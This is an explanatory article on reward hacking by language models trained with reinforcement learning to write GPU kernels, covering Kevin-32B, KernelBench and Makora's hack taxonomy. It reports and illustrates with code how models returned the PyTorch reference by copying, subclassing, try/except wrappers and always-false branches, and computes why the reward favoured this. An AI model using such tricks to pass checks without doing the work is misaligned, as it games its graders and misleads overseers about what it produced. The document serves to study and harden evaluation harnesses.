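# Kernel-writing models that fall back to the PyTorch reference implementation

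## How models are trained to write GPU kernels

Kernel-writing models are language models that take neural-network code written in PyTorch, a Python library, and replace its operations with faster custom programs for a graphics processor (GPU). Researchers train them by reinforcement learning. The model writes code, a program checks the output and measures the running time, and the model earns reward for correctness and for speed. Some of these models learned to return PyTorch code instead. The best-documented case comes from a team at Stanford University and Cognition AI. In *Kevin-32B*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) reported that models in their early experiments earned reward for returning the PyTorch code given in the task. That code is the reference implementation, which defines the correct output and the time to beat. An answer whose output comes from the reference implementation,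 or from the same PyTorch operators, is a fallback. Fallbacks are a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU and performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or several operations fused together. PyTorch comes with kernels for all its operations, many of them closed-source and tuned by experts, and in its default "eager" mode it runs them one after another. A GPU has a small amount of fast memory and a large amount of slow memory, so a chain of separate kernels spends much of its time moving intermediate results to and from slow memory. A fused kernel avoids these transfers. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) describes a fused kernel, written by a language model, that combines a matrix multiplication with a division, a summation and a scaling, and runs 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch. Another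 model-written kernel achieved a 13x speedup on multiplication by a diagonal matrix by scaling each row of the other matrix, which avoids multiplying by the zeros.

Gains like these matter because every large model runs the same few operations repeatedly. *KernelBench*, a blog post from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab that introduces the benchmark, argues that at the scale of ChatGPT even a 5% speedup saves real energy and money. Human experts write such kernels slowly. FlashAttention, a kernel that modern Transformer models depend on, appeared five years after the Transformer, and engineers took two years after the release of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs to port it to them.

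The models discussed here write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's dialect of C++, or in Triton, a language embedded in Python that hides more of the hardware. Both are hard for language models to write. CUDA makes up only 0.073% of The Stack v1.2, a large public collection of source code, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this scarcity explains many of the errors they saw.

### The task and the harness

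Most of these projects train or test on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations suited to fusion (such as a convolution, then a bias, then an activation function), and Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures.

Each task is a short Python file. It contains a class `Model`, whose `forward` function does the computation in PyTorch, and helper functions that generate random inputs of a fixed shape. The language model has to answer with a class `ModelNew` that computes the same thing using custom kernels. For the addition of two vectors, the exchange looks like this in outline:

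```python
# given: the reference implementation
class Model(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x, y):
        return x + y

# wanted: same output, custom kernel
class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x, y):
        return add_kernel(x, y)   # CUDA source, compiled on the spot
```

The CUDA source is stored as a text string in the same file, and a PyTorch utility compiles it when the file runs. So the answer is always a Python class with GPU code inside it. In their standard prompt, Ouyang and colleagues also let the model choose which operators to replace and which to keep in PyTorch.

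The evaluation harness is the program that compiles, runs, checks and times the model's answer. In a training project, it follows the steps below, which are shown with KernelBench's settings.

1. It finds the code in the model's response and checks the format. A response with no usable code goes no further.
2. It compiles the kernel.
3. It runs `ModelNew` on five sets of random inputs. Crashes and illegal memory accesses show up here.
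4. It compares each output with that of `Model` on the same input. Small numerical differences are harmless, because a kernel that adds numbers in a different order rounds them differently, so the harness accepts an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01. The Stanford lab itself describes this threshold as generous.
5. It times both versions: three warm-up runs, then 100 measured ones, of which it takes the mean. The speedup is the time of `Model` divided by the time of `ModelNew`. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the new code takes 1, the speedup is 2x.

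Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that no finite number of runs can prove that two programs always agree, but they checked whether a longer test would catch more errors than five inputs do. They ran 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. The 50 kernels that passed all five tests also passed all 100, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time. The other 31 had already failed because of compilation errors, runtime errors or outputs of the wrong shape. Five inputs are therefore enough to catch ordinary mistakes. The experiment is weaker evidence about code that training has shaped to pass the test, because none of these kernels came from a model trained on this harness.

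The five steps do not check how the output was produced. The harness compares only outputs and running times, so code that runs the reference implementation will always match it, with a speedup of about 1.0x.

Projects usually measure speedup against PyTorch eager mode. Some also measure against TorchInductor, PyTorch's optimising compiler, which fuses operations automatically. TorchInductor tends to be faster than eager mode on Levels 2 and 3, but its overhead can make it slower on the small single operations of Level 1.

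Models did poorly on the benchmark when it appeared in February 2025. DeepSeek-R1, among the strongest of those tested, beat PyTorch eager at its first attempt on 12% of Level 1 tasks, 36% of Level 2 and 2% of Level 3. DeepSeek-V3 produced no correct answer to any of 34 convolution tasks, even with 100 samples for each. When Ouyang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the error messages and timing profiles from its code and let it revise over ten turns, it beat PyTorch eager on 72% of Level 2 tasks, up from 36%.

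### Learning from a checked reward

KernelBench supplies tasks and a way to grade answers, but no solutions. Training by imitation would therefore require someone to write or generate a set of good kernels first. Reinforcement learning does not. The model writes several answers to a task, the harness scores each one, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with new tasks. No human reads the code during training, which saves labor but makes the method dependent on the harness.

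The reward has to account for both correctness and speed, since a fast kernel with the wrong output is worthless. Projects therefore use a correctness gate, which gives a kernel no reward unless its output matches the reference. Baronio and colleagues give a small fixed reward for passing the gate and add the speedup to it. *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, a later project from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab for a different maker's chips, also uses a gate. A kernel earns positive reward only if it compiles and passes the correctness checks, and the reward then grows with the speedup up to a cap of 3x.

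A raw reward is hard to interpret by itself. Is a speedup of 0.8x good? On a matrix multiplication that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years it may be excellent, and on an easy fusion task it is poor. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Baronio and colleagues used, handles this by comparing answers to the same task with one another. DeepSeek introduced it as a variant of an older method, PPO, which trains a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The result is the advantage of each response:

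advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. For example, if four responses to one task earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 3, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. Training pushes the model towards the last response and away from the two failures. The response that earned 1 gets no push, even though it was correct, because its reward equals the group's mean. If the other three had failed, the same response would have had the highest advantage of the four. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

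### Kevin

Kevin (short for "Kernel Devin") applies this recipe to CUDA. Reinforcement learning starts from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team. The model trains on 180 KernelBench tasks, 90 from Level 1 and 90 from Level 2.

Kevin is unusual in that its training includes practice at revising kernels. For each task, the model starts 16 separate attempts, or trajectories, of four turns each. After each turn, the harness sends the model an error message if the code failed, or the measured speedup and a request to go faster if it worked. With eight tasks in a batch, the harness compiles and tests 512 kernels before each round of updates. The full chains of thought from a few turns would have filled 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so the team passed on only a short summary of the reasoning, along with the code and the results.

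Each turn is a separate training example. Its reward is the score of the kernel written in that turn plus the discounted scores of later kernels. The discount factor is 0.4, so the next kernel's score counts at 40% and the one after that at 16%. A broken first draft therefore still gets some reward if it leads to a fast kernel.

The team had to repair the harness before training on it. Many KernelBench inputs were so small that the timings mostly measured the fixed overhead of launching a kernel, so the team enlarged the tensors. They also moved the evaluation into a sandbox so that one illegal memory access could not crash the whole run. The harness also ran the reference before the candidate, and the candidate's output could be placed in memory that still held the reference's answer. A kernel that computed only part of the result would then pass, because the rest of the correct answer was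 already there. The team fixed this by running the candidate first. This was a flaw in the test's memory handling and not a fallback, but it shows that a kernel can pass the comparison in step 4 without computing the whole result.

The instructions were also stricter than KernelBench's. In the prompt it later published, the team asks for raw CUDA and forbids `torch.nn`, PyTorch's neural-network module, except for storing parameters, grouping layers and initialising weights.

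The blog post about Kevin dates from 6 May 2025. A longer paper followed in July 2025, and a peer-reviewed version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2026), gives the same headline figures as the July paper. Correctness rose from 56% for the base model to 82% for Kevin, and the mean speedup over PyTorch eager rose from 0.53x to 1.10x, compared with 0.78x for OpenAI's o4-mini. The abstract does not mention reward hacking, which the team had described in both 2025 texts.

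These figures come from 100 tasks that Kevin had not trained on. Twenty were left over from KernelBench, and the team built the other 80 by the benchmark's own method, combining operators at random, having Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write the PyTorch, and inspecting the results by hand. Kevin generated 128 kernels for each task, in 16 trajectories of eight turns, and 82% is the share of tasks for which at least one kernel was correct. Its success rate on a single try is much lower. A version trained on single turns also reached 82% under the same conditions, but its speedup was only 0.85x, so training on multiple turns produced faster kernels without solving more tasks.

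The higher numbers in the blog post, 89% of tasks solved and a speedup of 1.41x, cover all of Levels 1 and 2, including the training tasks, because the team considered its 20 held-out tasks too few for a stable estimate. These numbers are not comparable with the later figures.

The fallbacks appeared earlier, in the first experiments with smaller models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Baronio and colleagues report three forms. Some answers copied the PyTorch reference implementation. Others put a faulty CUDA kernel inside a try/except block, which caught the error and ran the PyTorch functions instead. Others made the new class a subclass of the reference, so that it inherited the working PyTorch code and needed no CUDA.

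## The code patterns, and where a legitimate fallback ends

The fallbacks in Kevin's early experiments took only a few lines of Python. Baronio and colleagues published examples in their July 2025 paper, all for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six hacks that Makora, a company that builds GPU programming tools, observed while training language models to write Triton kernels.

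### Copying or calling the reference

The simplest fallback repeats the task's PyTorch code under the new class name:

```python
class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        relu = torch.nn.ReLU()     # PyTorch's own operator
        return relu(x)
```

This passes every step of a harness that checks only outputs and times. The file contains a class with the expected name and no GPU source that could fail to compile. It runs PyTorch's own ReLU kernel, which works on any valid input. The output matches the reference because the same kernel processed the same numbers, and the speedup is about 1.0x.

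Neither a stricter comparison nor more random inputs would help detect a fallback, because its output normally matches the PyTorch reference to the last digit. The Makora harness accepts a maximum difference of 0.001, compared with KernelBench's 0.01, and a genuine kernel that adds numbers in an unusual order might fail this tighter test.

Tehrani and colleagues call this hack the "Baseline Kernel". Their example is an LSTM, a type of layer that processes a sequence one step at a time. The answer keeps the layer from the reference and calls it:

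```python
    def forward(self, x, state):
        return self.lstm(x, state)     # the reference's layer, unchanged
```

Four of the other Makora hacks also leave the computation to PyTorch, but they add a custom kernel that does not affect the result.

| Makora's name for it | What the custom kernel does |
|---|---|
| Identity Kernel | Copies PyTorch's finished output unchanged |
| No-op Kernel | Adds zeros to a tensor, or multiplies it by ones |
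| Unused Output | Computes something that the function never returns |
| Forgotten Kernel | Nothing: the file defines it, but no line calls it |

The Identity Kernel looks like this for a GRU, another recurrent layer:

```python
        out, _ = self.gru(x, h0)       # PyTorch computes the answer
        return triton_copy(out)        # the Triton kernel copies it
```

The copy adds a pass through the GPU's slow memory, so this version should run slightly slower than a plain call to the reference. The extra kernel makes sense only if something besides correct output and speed, such as an instruction in the prompt or a check in the harness, requires a custom kernel to appear in the answer. The Unused Output and the Forgotten Kernel are harder to interpret, because a programmer who writes a kernel and then forgets to use it produces the same code.

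### Inheriting from the reference

A model can also return the reference without writing out any of its operations. The Kevin example names its class `ModelReLU`. With KernelBench's usual class name, it looks like this:

```python
class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        ...                        # CUDA implementation

class ModelNew(Model):             # Model is the reference
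    pass
```

If a Python file defines two classes with the same name, the name refers to the later one, and Python gives no warning. The harness looks up `ModelNew` after the whole file has run, so it gets the empty class at the bottom. That class has no `forward` method of its own, so Python runs the reference's `forward`, which it inherits from `Model`.

A subclass also inherits the reference's constructor, which creates the weights. A convolution layer starts with random weights, and two versions of a network can produce matching outputs only if their weights are the same. Because the subclass creates its weights exactly as the reference does, they match if the harness starts both versions from the same random seed. When Kevin writes a genuine kernel, its code has to initialize the weights explicitly. In one answer, for a 3D convolution followed by three functions that take little compute,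 the constructor allocates the weights and then fills them according to PyTorch's default rule for such layers.

The CUDA code above the subclass may never be compiled. In the example in Kevin's prompt, the compile command is at the top level of the file, where a broken kernel would stop Python before it reached the second class. In Kevin's convolution answer, the command is inside the first class's constructor, so compilation starts only when the harness creates an object of that class. The harness never does so once the second class has taken over the name, so the answer would pass even if the CUDA source were nonsense.

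All of this works only if the name `Model` exists when the answer runs. Whether it does depends on how the harness loads the code. A common way is `exec()`, a Python function that runs a string of text as code. The string can use names that already exist, and the names that it defines remain available afterwards. Real Python's *Python's exec()*, a programming tutorial, demonstrates this with a list called `numbers`: the executed string adds up the squares of the even numbers in the list, and the program can read the total later. A harness that runs the reference and then the answer in the same namespace, or table of names, gives the answer access to the reference class:

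```python
names = {}
exec(reference_source, names)      # defines Model
exec(answer_source, names)         # can now inherit from Model
```

If the harness loaded the reference code and the model's answer into separate namespaces, the line `class ModelNew(Model)` would stop with an error unless the answer included its own copy of the reference class. Baronio and colleagues do not describe how their harness loaded the two. But a comment in their example identifies `Model` as the reference implementation, and they list subclassing among the hacks that let the model avoid writing CUDA. An answer that crashed would have received no reward, so either the two must have shared a namespace or the answer must have included a copy of the class.

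Running each answer in its own process does not necessarily hide the reference class from it. In *Why untrusted kernel evaluation needs process isolation and how we built it*, Union.ai, which sells software for running machine-learning jobs, describes an evaluator that gives each kernel a separate process without access to the network or the file system. This protects other evaluations from a crash, but the evaluator executes a single file containing both `Model` and `ModelNew` inside that process, so the answer can still reach the reference.

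### A try/except block around the kernel

Python signals an error by raising an exception, which normally stops the program. If the error occurs inside a `try` block, Python jumps to the matching `except` block and continues from there. Baronio and colleagues show only the skeleton of the model's code. A filled-in version could look like this:

```python
    def forward(self, x):
        try:
            op = load_inline(...)      # compile the CUDA source
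            return op.relu(x)          # launch the kernel
        except Exception:
            print("Kernel failed, using PyTorch")
            return torch.nn.ReLU()(x)
```

The `except` line catches almost any error. The message in Kevin's example reports a failed compilation, but it would also appear if the kernel had compiled and the call to it had failed.

Kevin's harness distinguishes five outcomes: an unparseable answer, a compilation error, a runtime error, a wrong output, and a correct output. With PyTorch in the `except` branch, the harness reports many compilation and runtime errors as correct outputs.

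This also deprives the model of the error messages it would use to repair its code on the next turn. After a successful fallback, the model instead reads that its answer "was correct but can be made faster", together with a speedup. The feedback template has no place for printed text, so the model does not see the printed warning. It can see its previous code, but the feedback does not show that the kernel failed.

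A try/except block cannot rescue every broken kernel, however. What matters is whether the failure raises an exception, and when.

| Failure | Where the error appears | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The CUDA source does not compile | At the compile command | PyTorch runs and the answer passes |
| The code passes an argument of the wrong type | At the call to the kernel | PyTorch runs and the answer passes |
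| The kernel computes wrong numbers | Nowhere | The comparison with the reference fails |
| The kernel accesses memory illegally | Usually at a later CUDA call | The answer fails, and the process can no longer use the GPU |

A `try` block catches a compilation error only if compilation happens inside it. If the compile command is at the top of the file and the `try` block is inside `forward`, the file fails before the block runs. Triton compiles a kernel when the program first launches it, so a `try` block around the launch catches the error.

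Wrong values raise no exception because neither CUDA nor PyTorch can detect them. The kernel finishes, `forward` returns its output, and the harness rejects it. In KernelBench's test of 100 generated kernels, 50 failed. An `except` branch could not have rescued the 19 that returned wrong values, and could have rescued at most the other 31.

These proportions come from models that had no training on the harness, and they will differ between models. But failures that an `except` branch can hide were also common in Kevin's project. When Baronio and colleagues trained QwQ-32B on single turns, many of its kernels received no reward even though they were nearly correct, often needing only a syntax or compilation fix. The ones that did not compile would have passed with a PyTorch fallback around the compile command.

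### Illegal memory accesses

A kernel accesses memory illegally when it reads or writes an address that does not belong to its process. This mistake is easy to make in CUDA, where the programmer calculates the position of every element by hand.

The error appears late because the CPU and the GPU work in parallel. When a Python program launches a kernel, it places the kernel in a queue and continues without waiting for the result. The example code in Kevin's prompt launches its kernel and immediately returns the output tensor, without checking for errors. If such a kernel is launched inside a `try` block and accesses memory illegally, the program may leave the block before the error appears.

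1. The launch puts the kernel in the queue. Python sees no error.
2. `forward` returns the output tensor, and Python leaves the `try` block.
3. The GPU runs the kernel and detects the illegal access.
4. The harness waits for the GPU, or reads the output in order to compare it. Only now does the exception appear, outside the block.

The PyTorch branch never runs, and the harness records a runtime error.

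A model could avoid this by adding a command inside the `try` block that waits for the GPU. Python would then catch the exception in time and run the PyTorch branch, but that branch would normally fail too. An illegal access makes the process's CUDA context unusable. The context is the state that the GPU driver keeps for a process, including its allocated memory and loaded kernels. Further CUDA operations in the same process, including PyTorch's own ReLU, return errors, and the usual remedy is to start a new process.

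This is why Baronio and colleagues had to sandbox their evaluations. Union.ai's post describes the same problem when evaluating thousands of kernels, where a crash in one makes every later result from that process untrustworthy. Union.ai has a commercial interest in sandboxes, but its account agrees with the Kevin team's.

Some memory errors raise no exception. PyTorch reserves GPU memory in large blocks and divides them among tensors, so a kernel that reads past the end of one tensor may read memory that still belongs to the process. The kernel then keeps running and computes with the wrong values, and its output fails the comparison with the reference.

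So a try/except fallback mainly helps when the code does not compile or Python cannot call it properly, and it does little when a kernel starts and then goes wrong.

### A branch that always selects PyTorch

A fallback can also run without any error. In the hack that Tehrani and colleagues call "Ghost Optimization", the answer contains an optimised kernel and a PyTorch version, and an `if` statement chooses between them. The condition always selects PyTorch. Their example concerns attention, the central operation of Transformer models:

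```python
    def forward(self, q, k, v):
        if self._ext is None:                    # always true
            return pytorch_attention(q, k, v)
        return triton_attention(q, k, v)         # never runs
```

In the harness, this behaves the same as a direct call to PyTorch, because the condition holds on every test input and timed run. The Triton kernel never launches, so Triton never compiles it, and it may contain any number of mistakes. But a person who skims the file sees an optimised kernel with a sensible precaution in front of it.

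The name `_ext` suggests how such code can arise. Programmers often use it for a compiled extension, and a common way to load one is to try once, in the constructor, and to remember whether it worked:

```python
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        try:
            self._ext = load_inline(...)
        except Exception:
            self._ext = None
```

With this constructor, the condition in `forward` is false whenever compilation succeeds, so the optimised kernel runs. The Makora example shows only the `if` statement, so we can't tell from it why `_ext` is always empty. The answer may never try to compile anything, or it may try and fail every time. In the second case, the Ghost Optimization is a try/except fallback spread over two functions.

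Spreading it out keeps the time spent handling the error out of the measurement. A `try` block inside `forward` hits the same error on every call, including the 100 timed ones, while a block in the constructor handles it once, before timing begins.

### When a fallback is ordinary engineering

Legitimate software uses all of these constructs. PyTorch's own attention function uses a fast kernel such as FlashAttention when the hardware, data type and input shape allow it, and a slower general implementation when they don't. Libraries with optional CUDA extensions often load them in a `try` block, so that the library still works on machines where the extension won't compile. Users of this software need a correct result for every input, and would rather get it slowly than not at all.

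A KernelBench task gives much less reason for such a precaution. It fixes the shapes of the inputs in advance. Ouyang and colleagues chose to test only those shapes because they wanted specialised kernels, and they did not ask for code that works on others. So the kernel has to handle one case. Consider an answer with a typical restriction on shape:

```python
    def forward(self, x):
        if x.shape[1] % 128 == 0:      # width divisible by 128
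            return fast_relu(x)        # custom kernel
        return torch.relu(x)           # PyTorch
```

If the task's tensors are 16,384 elements wide, the custom kernel runs every time, and the last line is a harmless fallback that is never used. If they are 1,000 elements wide, PyTorch runs every time, and the same code is a Ghost Optimization. A reader can't tell which case applies without knowing which inputs the harness uses.

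Whether a fallback is legitimate also depends on what the task asked for, and kernel projects differ on this more than their shared use of KernelBench suggests. KernelBench's usual prompt lets the model choose which operators to replace, which encourages answers that use a custom kernel for one part of a network and PyTorch for the rest.

Kevin's stricter prompt requires the model to replace the PyTorch operators with raw CUDA kernels and allows `torch.nn` only for the bookkeeping around a layer. Kevin's convolution answer uses `torch.nn` to store and initialize the weights, then computes the convolution and the three functions that follow it in a single CUDA kernel.

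Taken literally, the ban on `torch.nn` doesn't cover PyTorch operators outside that module, such as `torch.matmul` for matrix multiplication. The reference for the convolution task uses two such operators, `torch.tanh` and `torch.clamp`. An answer that called these functions would respect the ban but violate the instruction to replace PyTorch operators. The intention of the prompt is clear enough, but a model that looked only at the list of forbidden names could miss it.

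An evaluation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sets a looser task. In METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), the model receives a PyTorch module and has to write a faster one with the same input-output behaviour. That objective does not mention a custom kernel. KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task shows what difference this makes. The trick of scaling the rows directly does not need CUDA, because PyTorch can do it in one line:

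```python
return diag.unsqueeze(1) * mat     # no custom kernel
```

This should be much faster than the reference because, like the model-written CUDA kernel for this task, it avoids the reference's wasted work. It is a good solution to METR's task, but it breaks the rules of Kevin's prompt because PyTorch still does the multiplication.

The table applies the three sets of instructions to four possible answers.

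| Answer | KernelBench's usual prompt | METR's objective | Kevin's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | Fails: replaces nothing | Fails: not faster | Breaks the rules |
| Faster version in pure PyTorch | Doubtful: no custom kernel | Acceptable | Breaks the rules |
| Custom kernel for some operators, PyTorch for the rest | Acceptable | Acceptable if faster | Breaks the rules |
| Custom kernel, with PyTorch only for shapes outside the test | Acceptable | Acceptable if faster | Breaks the rules, but does no harm |

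Sources disagree about whether partly custom answers are legitimate. KernelBench's prompt explicitly allows a model to replace some operators and leave others in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues treated it as reward hacking when a model wrote kernels for the operators that need little compute and left the convolution in PyTorch. Tehrani and colleagues at Makora take a position in between, objecting to answers in which no custom kernel does meaningful work. That seems to leave room for an answer that keeps some operators in PyTorch.

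A drawback of Kevin's stricter rule is that it also excludes the harmless spare branch in the last row and answers in which PyTorch's own kernel is the best choice for one step. A programmer who wanted the fastest network might keep PyTorch's highly tuned matrix multiplication and write kernels for everything around it. But the Kevin team wanted a model that could write CUDA, and such an answer would have given the model no practice on the difficult part.

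A kernel can avoid most of the reference's work without being a fallback. The fast diagonal-matrix kernel skips almost all of the reference's arithmetic, and it is a legitimate optimisation because the skipped terms are always zero. Tehrani and colleagues found KernelBench tasks that a kernel could solve by filling the output with a constant or by leaving out redundant operations, and they removed such tasks from their version of the benchmark. A kernel that fills in the right constant exploits a badly designed task, but it is not a fallback, because it is a custom kernel that gives the correct output.

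The definition of reward hacking doesn't depend on what the model was trying to do, either. A small model may write a `try` block simply because careful Python programs often contain one, and the definition still covers this case. Kevin's example prints a message that the custom kernel has failed and the default ReLU is replacing it. In a company's software, that message would be useful because an engineer could read it and repair the kernel. During training, no one reads it, and the harness records a correct answer.

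A fallback is a hack when the task calls for a custom kernel, PyTorch produces the output on the inputs used for scoring, and the model still gets credit for a kernel. The same code is ordinary engineering when the user only wants a correct result, or when the PyTorch branch handles inputs the custom kernel was never meant to support. A harness that records only correctness and running time cannot distinguish these cases, so the reward for a fallback depends entirely on how the harness scores a correct answer that runs at about the reference's speed (1.0x).

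## What the reward pays for returning the reference

Baronio and colleagues score each of Kevin's kernels on correctness and speed. If the output is correct, the score S is

S = 0.3 + (baseline time ÷ kernel time)

and if the output is wrong, or the code does not compile or run, S is 0. The fraction is the speedup over PyTorch eager.

A copy of the reference runs at about 1.0x and gets a reward of 1.3, while a genuine, working kernel that runs at 0.6x gets 0.9. That speed is realistic, since Kevin's first kernel for layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, ran at 0.6x in a worked example published by Baronio and colleagues. A kernel that fails to compile because of a single typo gets 0, however fast it would have been.

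Ouyang and colleagues have a good reason for recommending credit below 1.0x during training. Experts have tuned PyTorch's kernels so well that matching even a fraction of their speed is useful. But a reward that rises with speed and gives credit to a genuine kernel at 0.6x gives more to a copy of the reference at 1.0x, unless another part of the harness distinguishes them.

### How fast a genuine kernel has to be

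Suppose a model's genuine kernels are correct with probability p and have a speedup of s when they are. Their average score is p × (0.3 + s), while a copy earns 1.3 every time. Writing a kernel therefore pays better than copying only if

s > 1.3/p − 0.3

The table applies this formula to some illustrative success rates.

| Probability that a genuine kernel is correct | Speedup it needs to beat copying |
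|---|---|
| 0.01 | 129.7x |
| 0.1 | 12.7x |
| 0.25 | 4.9x |
| 0.5 | 2.3x |
| 1 | 1.0x |

A model that succeeds one time in ten would need a 12.7x speedup each time it succeeded to match the average reward for returning the reference. That is close to the 13x that a model achieved on KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task, where almost all of the reference's work was unnecessary. GRPO reinforces the answers that get higher rewards, even though the model doesn't do this calculation.

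On some tasks, beating PyTorch is hard even for a model that makes no mistakes. When Ouyang and colleagues put examples of optimised kernels in the prompt, OpenAI's o1 applied tiling, which processes a matrix in blocks that fit in fast memory, on 77% of the matrix-multiplication variants in Level 1. Its kernels were faster than its earlier attempts but still slower than PyTorch eager because they did not use the GPU's dedicated matrix units. Under Kevin's score, a copy of the PyTorch reference would have earned a higher reward than any of these kernels.

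In Kevin's final evaluation, Baronio and colleagues recorded the fastest correct kernel from each eight-turn trajectory. QwQ-32B, the base model, produced at least one correct kernel in 11% of its trajectories, and its mean speedup was 0.08x, counting failures as zero. Kevin did so in 46% of its trajectories, and its mean speedup was 0.40x. These results imply average scores of about 0.11 for QwQ-32B's best kernels and 0.54 for Kevin's, compared with 1.3 for a copy of the reference.

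A correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch appeared in 3% of QwQ-32B's trajectories and 15% of Kevin's. So even after training, a copy of the PyTorch reference would have outscored the best of eight kernels in about 85% of trajectories. This comparison is hypothetical, because by then the harness gave fallbacks a score of 0. It also averages over 100 tasks, and on some of them Kevin's kernels were much faster than PyTorch.

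Baronio and colleagues don't report a comparable success rate for the 7-billion-parameter model that produced the early fallbacks. QwQ-32B is much stronger and needed up to eight tries to reach 11%, so p = 0.1 is probably too high for a single attempt by the smaller model.

Changing the 0.3 bonus for correctness would not have solved the problem. With a bonus of w, a copy earns 1 + w. An attempt at a genuine kernel that is correct with probability p needs a speedup above (1 + w)/p − w to earn more on average. At p = 0.1, that is 10x with no bonus and 19x with a bonus of 1. A smaller bonus lowers the required speedup, but a copy still earns 1.0 from the speed term alone.

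Baronio and colleagues tried bonuses of 0 and 1 on QwQ-32B to find a good balance between correctness and speed. With a bonus of 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored speed less, and its reward levelled off and then fell. With no bonus, the reward also levelled off. The team chose 0.3 after trials on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so some early runs may have rewarded a copy of the reference with slightly more or less than 1.3.

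They also tried giving partial credit for code that compiled or ran. This rewards attempts that come close, but a copy of the reference also compiles and runs, so it gets the same credit. In their trials, partial credit led the model to produce kernels that compiled but were incorrect.

### A try/except block as insurance

A model can also write a real kernel and put PyTorch in an `except` branch. Adding this fallback carries no penalty, and the answer still earns 1.3 if the kernel raises an exception.

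The table compares the same kernel with and without such a block. The probabilities are illustrative, and the scores follow from Kevin's formula.

| What the CUDA kernel does | Probability | Score without the block | Score with the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, at 0.6x | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Raises an exception | 0.7 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Returns wrong values without an error | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 1.00 |

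The block raises the average score about elevenfold, and 0.91 of the resulting 1.00 comes from runs in which PyTorch computed the output. A plain copy of the reference still scores higher, at 1.3, because it never returns wrong values.

With the block in place, a kernel that fails to compile scores higher than a working kernel that is slower than PyTorch. If the model fixes a compilation error and the kernel then runs at 0.6x, the score falls from 1.3 to 0.9. If the repaired kernel compiles but returns wrong values, the score falls to 0. Until its working kernels were faster than PyTorch, the model would be discouraged by this reward from making the small repairs through which it might learn to write CUDA.

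When does a wrapped kernel earn more than a copy? Both earn 1.3 when the kernel raises an exception, so only the other cases matter. If u is the probability of silently wrong values, the wrapped kernel does better on average when

s > 1 + 1.3 × u/p

In the illustration, u is twice p, so working kernels would need a 3.6x speedup for wrapping to beat copying. Without the block, they would need 12.7x. If no failure is silent, u is zero and every failure earns as much as a copy. Wrapping then beats copying as soon as the working kernels exceed 1.0x, whatever the success rate.

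KernelBench's test of 100 generated kernels gives a more realistic split, with 50 correct and 19 returning wrong values. At those proportions, wrapping is better than copying only if working kernels have a speedup of at least 1.5x. Without the block, they would need at least 2.3x to be better than copying.

Falling back to the reference when a kernel raises an error helps less as models improve, because their remaining mistakes tend not to raise errors. When Ouyang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 feedback over ten turns, it found a working kernel for more than 90% of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks. The kernels that still failed almost always ran but returned wrong outputs.

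The fallback gets the full 1.3 only if the answer also handles the error quickly. A failed compilation can take seconds, while many reference implementations run in milliseconds. If the answer tries to compile its kernel again in every timed run, its speedup drops almost to zero and the fallback gets only the 0.3 for correctness. The average in the table would then be 0.30, still more than three times the bare kernel's score.

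### Copying over four turns

In Kevin's multi-turn training, with its discount factor of 0.4, the reward for the first of four turns is

R₁ = S₁ + 0.4 × S₂ + 0.16 × S₃ + 0.064 × S₄

If all four answers are copies, the first turn's reward is 1.3 × 1.624, or about 2.11. The later turns' rewards are smaller because fewer scores follow them.

Baronio and colleagues published two trajectories that show how genuine work compares with copying the reference. On the 3D convolution task, the first four turns produced a speedup of 1.06x, then a compilation error, then 0.61x and 1.19x. On the layer normalisation task, they produced 0.6x, then 4.27x, then two failures. Both trajectories continued, but the table applies the training formula only to these first four turns and to four hypothetical copies.

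| Turn | Reward for copying every time | Reward in the convolution trajectory | Reward in the layer normalisation trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.11 | 1.60 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 0.60 | 4.57 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.49 | 0 |

Two of the convolution kernels were faster than PyTorch, but the first three turns still received less reward than copying the reference would have. The layer normalisation trajectory received more reward in its first two turns than copying would have, because its second kernel was more than four times as fast as PyTorch. If a model wrote its own first kernel at 0.6x PyTorch's speed and its last two turns failed, its second kernel would need to reach at least 2.7x to match the reward for copying the reference in all four turns.

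This is partly because the reward adds the scores up, which favours a steady series of good scores, and copying produces one without risk. Baronio and colleagues also tested a version that took the largest discounted score instead. With the same discount, the first turn's reward would then be only 1.3 for four copies, compared with 1.36 for the convolution trajectory and 1.83 for the layer normalisation trajectory. The team chose the sum with a discount of 0.4 because it gave the best results when the trained model revised its kernels over eight turns.

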